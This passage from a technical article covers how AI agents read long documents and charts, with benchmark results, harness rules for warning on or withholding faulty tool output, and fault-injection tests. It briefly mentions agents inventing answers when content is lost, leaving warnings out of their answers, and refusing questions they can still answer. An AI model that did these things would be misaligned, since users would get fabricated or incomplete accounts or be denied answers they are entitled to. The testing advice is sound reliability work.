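The text came from ServiceNow's own OCR software, which the researchers say isn't state of the art, so a better extractor might narrow the gap. Images also didn't fully replace text. On 19% to 25% of questions, only one of the two formats led to a correct answer.

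Rendering pages as images can also fail silently. The researchers sent at most 50 images per request, so the models did not receive the later pages of longer documents. When those documents were included, GPT-5.4's accuracy with images fell from 68.6% to 63.5%, while its accuracy with text hardly changed. A harness that applies such a limit should report it, just as an extractor should report a cut.

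Ak, Mohta and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA*, found that an agent can do better by choosing what to look at. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same set of public PDFs:

| Input | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 48.0% | 27,000 |
| All pages as images | 47.7% | 32,000 |
| The PDF itself, sent to the API | 52.2% | 80,000 |
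| The five most relevant pages as images | 53.3% | 7,600 |
| An agent with six tools | 62.5% | 20,000 |

The agent got a list of the document's sections, figures and tables. It could search the text, open pages as images, and fetch a single figure or table. On a second benchmark, its lead over the five-page method was too small to be reliable. With the smallest model tested, Qwen3.5-4B, the agent did worse than sending the model every page. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, so current models would probably score higher throughout.

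A crop may also work better than a full page. In *Found but Not Read*, Xia, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 16 page images that almost always included the right page. Adding OCR text raised its accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Adding crops of the same passages, without enlarging them, recovered about 90% of that gain. Drawing red boxes around the passages on the full pages didn't help. The model could read the evidence but had trouble finding it. A tool could therefore return the picture from slide 7 on its own as well as the whole slide.

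### Dense charts

A model that receives a chart can still misread it. In ParseBench-2, Doulcet and colleagues scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 94.1 out of 100 on tables but 74.1 on charts, at a cost of 6.5 cents a page. Specialised parsers did better on charts, with LlamaIndex's own best product scoring 92.6 at 2.8 cents a page and Reducto, in which the authors have no stake, scoring 89.1 at 3 cents. The lowest chart score was 1.2, and several products by default described charts without extracting the numbers.

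When models extract data from charts, they mostly get the values wrong, not the labels. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) reports wrong labels in at most 1.4% of cases, but a 22.8% rate of wrong values for GPT-5.1. Line and area charts were especially hard because the model has to estimate values from a curve. *EpiCurveBench* (2026) tested leading models on 1,000 real charts of disease outbreaks, some of which would take a person up to three hours to transcribe. Even with reasoning and tools, the models fell well short of usable results. Similar models score above 89% on simpler charts with printed values. That study came out in May, and newer models may do better.

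Slide 7 has only four bars, so rendering it would probably work. With a line chart of 40 quarterly figures, rendering could replace an obvious gap with believable wrong numbers. Doulcet and colleagues treat that as the worse outcome, deducting at least ten points for an error that could mislead a reader and at least five for one that leaves a visible gap. The weighting is their judgement rather than a measurement, but it is sensible for agents too. A tool that reads values from a picture should label them as estimates.

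For most documents, the evidence favours extracting text first and rendering only the pages listed as omitted. Rendering every page makes more sense for short, highly visual files such as slide decks.

### Three objections

Warnings take up context that the model could use for the document, but they don't have to take much. The warnings in *Outcome Monitors* added about 7% to the cost of a run, while having a second model review each call added 498%. Hermes Agent keeps its warning short by listing page ranges instead of 198 separate pages. Preserving formatting takes more context. The output of Zhao and colleagues' parser uses about twice as many tokens as plain text.

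A second worry is that false alarms will teach agents to ignore warnings. This is plausible in a long conversation, but most of the measured harm comes from agents taking false alarms seriously. *Outcome Monitors* included 114 pairs of runs without faults, in which agents completed 74 tasks with the warning system on and 74 with it off, but five tasks succeeded only with it on and five only with it off. Warning less often seems to do little harm. Attaching a warning at every step produced about 600 warnings per model, and limiting them to suspicious results cut that to between 80 and 91, with no detectable loss in completed tasks.

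Strict tools can also reject files that are mostly usable. Rejecting a 311-page PDF over one blank page is worse than returning the rest without reporting the blank page. The "partial" status is meant for such files, and a tool should report "failed" only when it has no content to return.

### When to withhold and when to warn

SilentGuard nearly eliminated wrong counts by withholding suspect results, but it does so only when it has strong evidence. The rule in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* depends on how likely a failed check is to be a false alarm. For a check learned from examples, the estimate is:

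false-alarm rate = 1 / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of clean examples on which the check held. The harness withholds the result if the rate is 1% or less and warns otherwise. Checks that must hold on any correct API count as having a rate of zero. A learned check would need at least 98 clean examples to qualify for withholding, and none in the study did. When the harness withheld results on learned checks anyway, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% with warnings.

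The study didn't cover documents, but the same rule would suggest something like this:

| What the check finds | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An exception message where the text should be | Withhold it as content and return an error | It isn't part of the document |
| A cut in the middle of a table row | Withhold that row and give the number of missing rows | 48,750 could become 48,7 |
| A printed total that doesn't match its rows | Warn | The document itself may contain the mistake |
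| A page with almost no characters | Warn | The page may be blank |
| An unread picture | Warn | The rest of the text is sound |

Most document failures call for a warning. A harness for high-stakes work could also hold back the agent's final answer until the agent has opened each relevant omitted item or mentioned it to the user. That would catch agents that notice a warning but leave it out of their answer, though it would require extra calls.

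### Breaking the tool on purpose

A developer can find out whether any of this works by breaking the tool and asking a question with a known answer. Suppose the test deck is a version of the invented one in which slide 7 has a native chart, so that the agent can normally answer "the South". Three faults cover most of the failures in this field:

| Fault | How to cause it | How to confirm it | What the tool should return |
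|---|---|---|---|
| Missing library | Uninstall python-pptx | Importing it fails in the tool's own process | "failed", with the library's name |
| No text layer | Export the deck to PDF and rebuild it from page images | pdftotext finds no text | "failed", with OCR as the next step |
| Chart without data | Paste the chart back as a picture | The chart's data is gone from the archive | "partial", with slide 7 listed |

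Testers who inject faults into a tool can easily forget to confirm that the faults took effect. In *From Logs to Faults* (2026), researchers broke single stages of systems that search documents and answer questions. Judges could confirm a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs, partly because the rest of the system can compensate for the fault. A document tool might also compensate by switching to a fallback. Before collecting any data, Kraishan ran a self-test on every task to check that each fault occurred exactly once and that fault-free runs stayed fault-free.

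The developer can then compare the normal output with the broken output, item by item. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) does this for parsers by checking whether each element on a page keeps both its position and its text after a disturbance. For a tool with an omitted list, the useful figure is:

disclosure rate = lost items on the omitted list / all lost items

A tool that loses ten items and lists nine scores 0.9, and the tenth is a silent failure.

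The agent needs testing as well as the tool. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and changes their responses. The agents tested, which used older models, passed most tests with execution faults, averaging 8.6 to 10 out of 10 depending on the fault, but averaged 4.2 to 5.2 with data-quality faults. Changing responses is convenient but bypasses the real tool, whereas uninstalling a library tests the extractor, the harness and the agent together.

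Testing each fault requires at least two questions, one that depends on the lost content and one that doesn't. The first, "Which region grew most?", tests whether the agent invents an answer. The second, "Which market is the largest?", tests whether the agent now refuses to answer even though it can still read the answer on slide 8. Each question should also be repeated several times.

If the tool has a coverage check, the developer should break that too, for example by removing poppler from Hermes Agent's machine.
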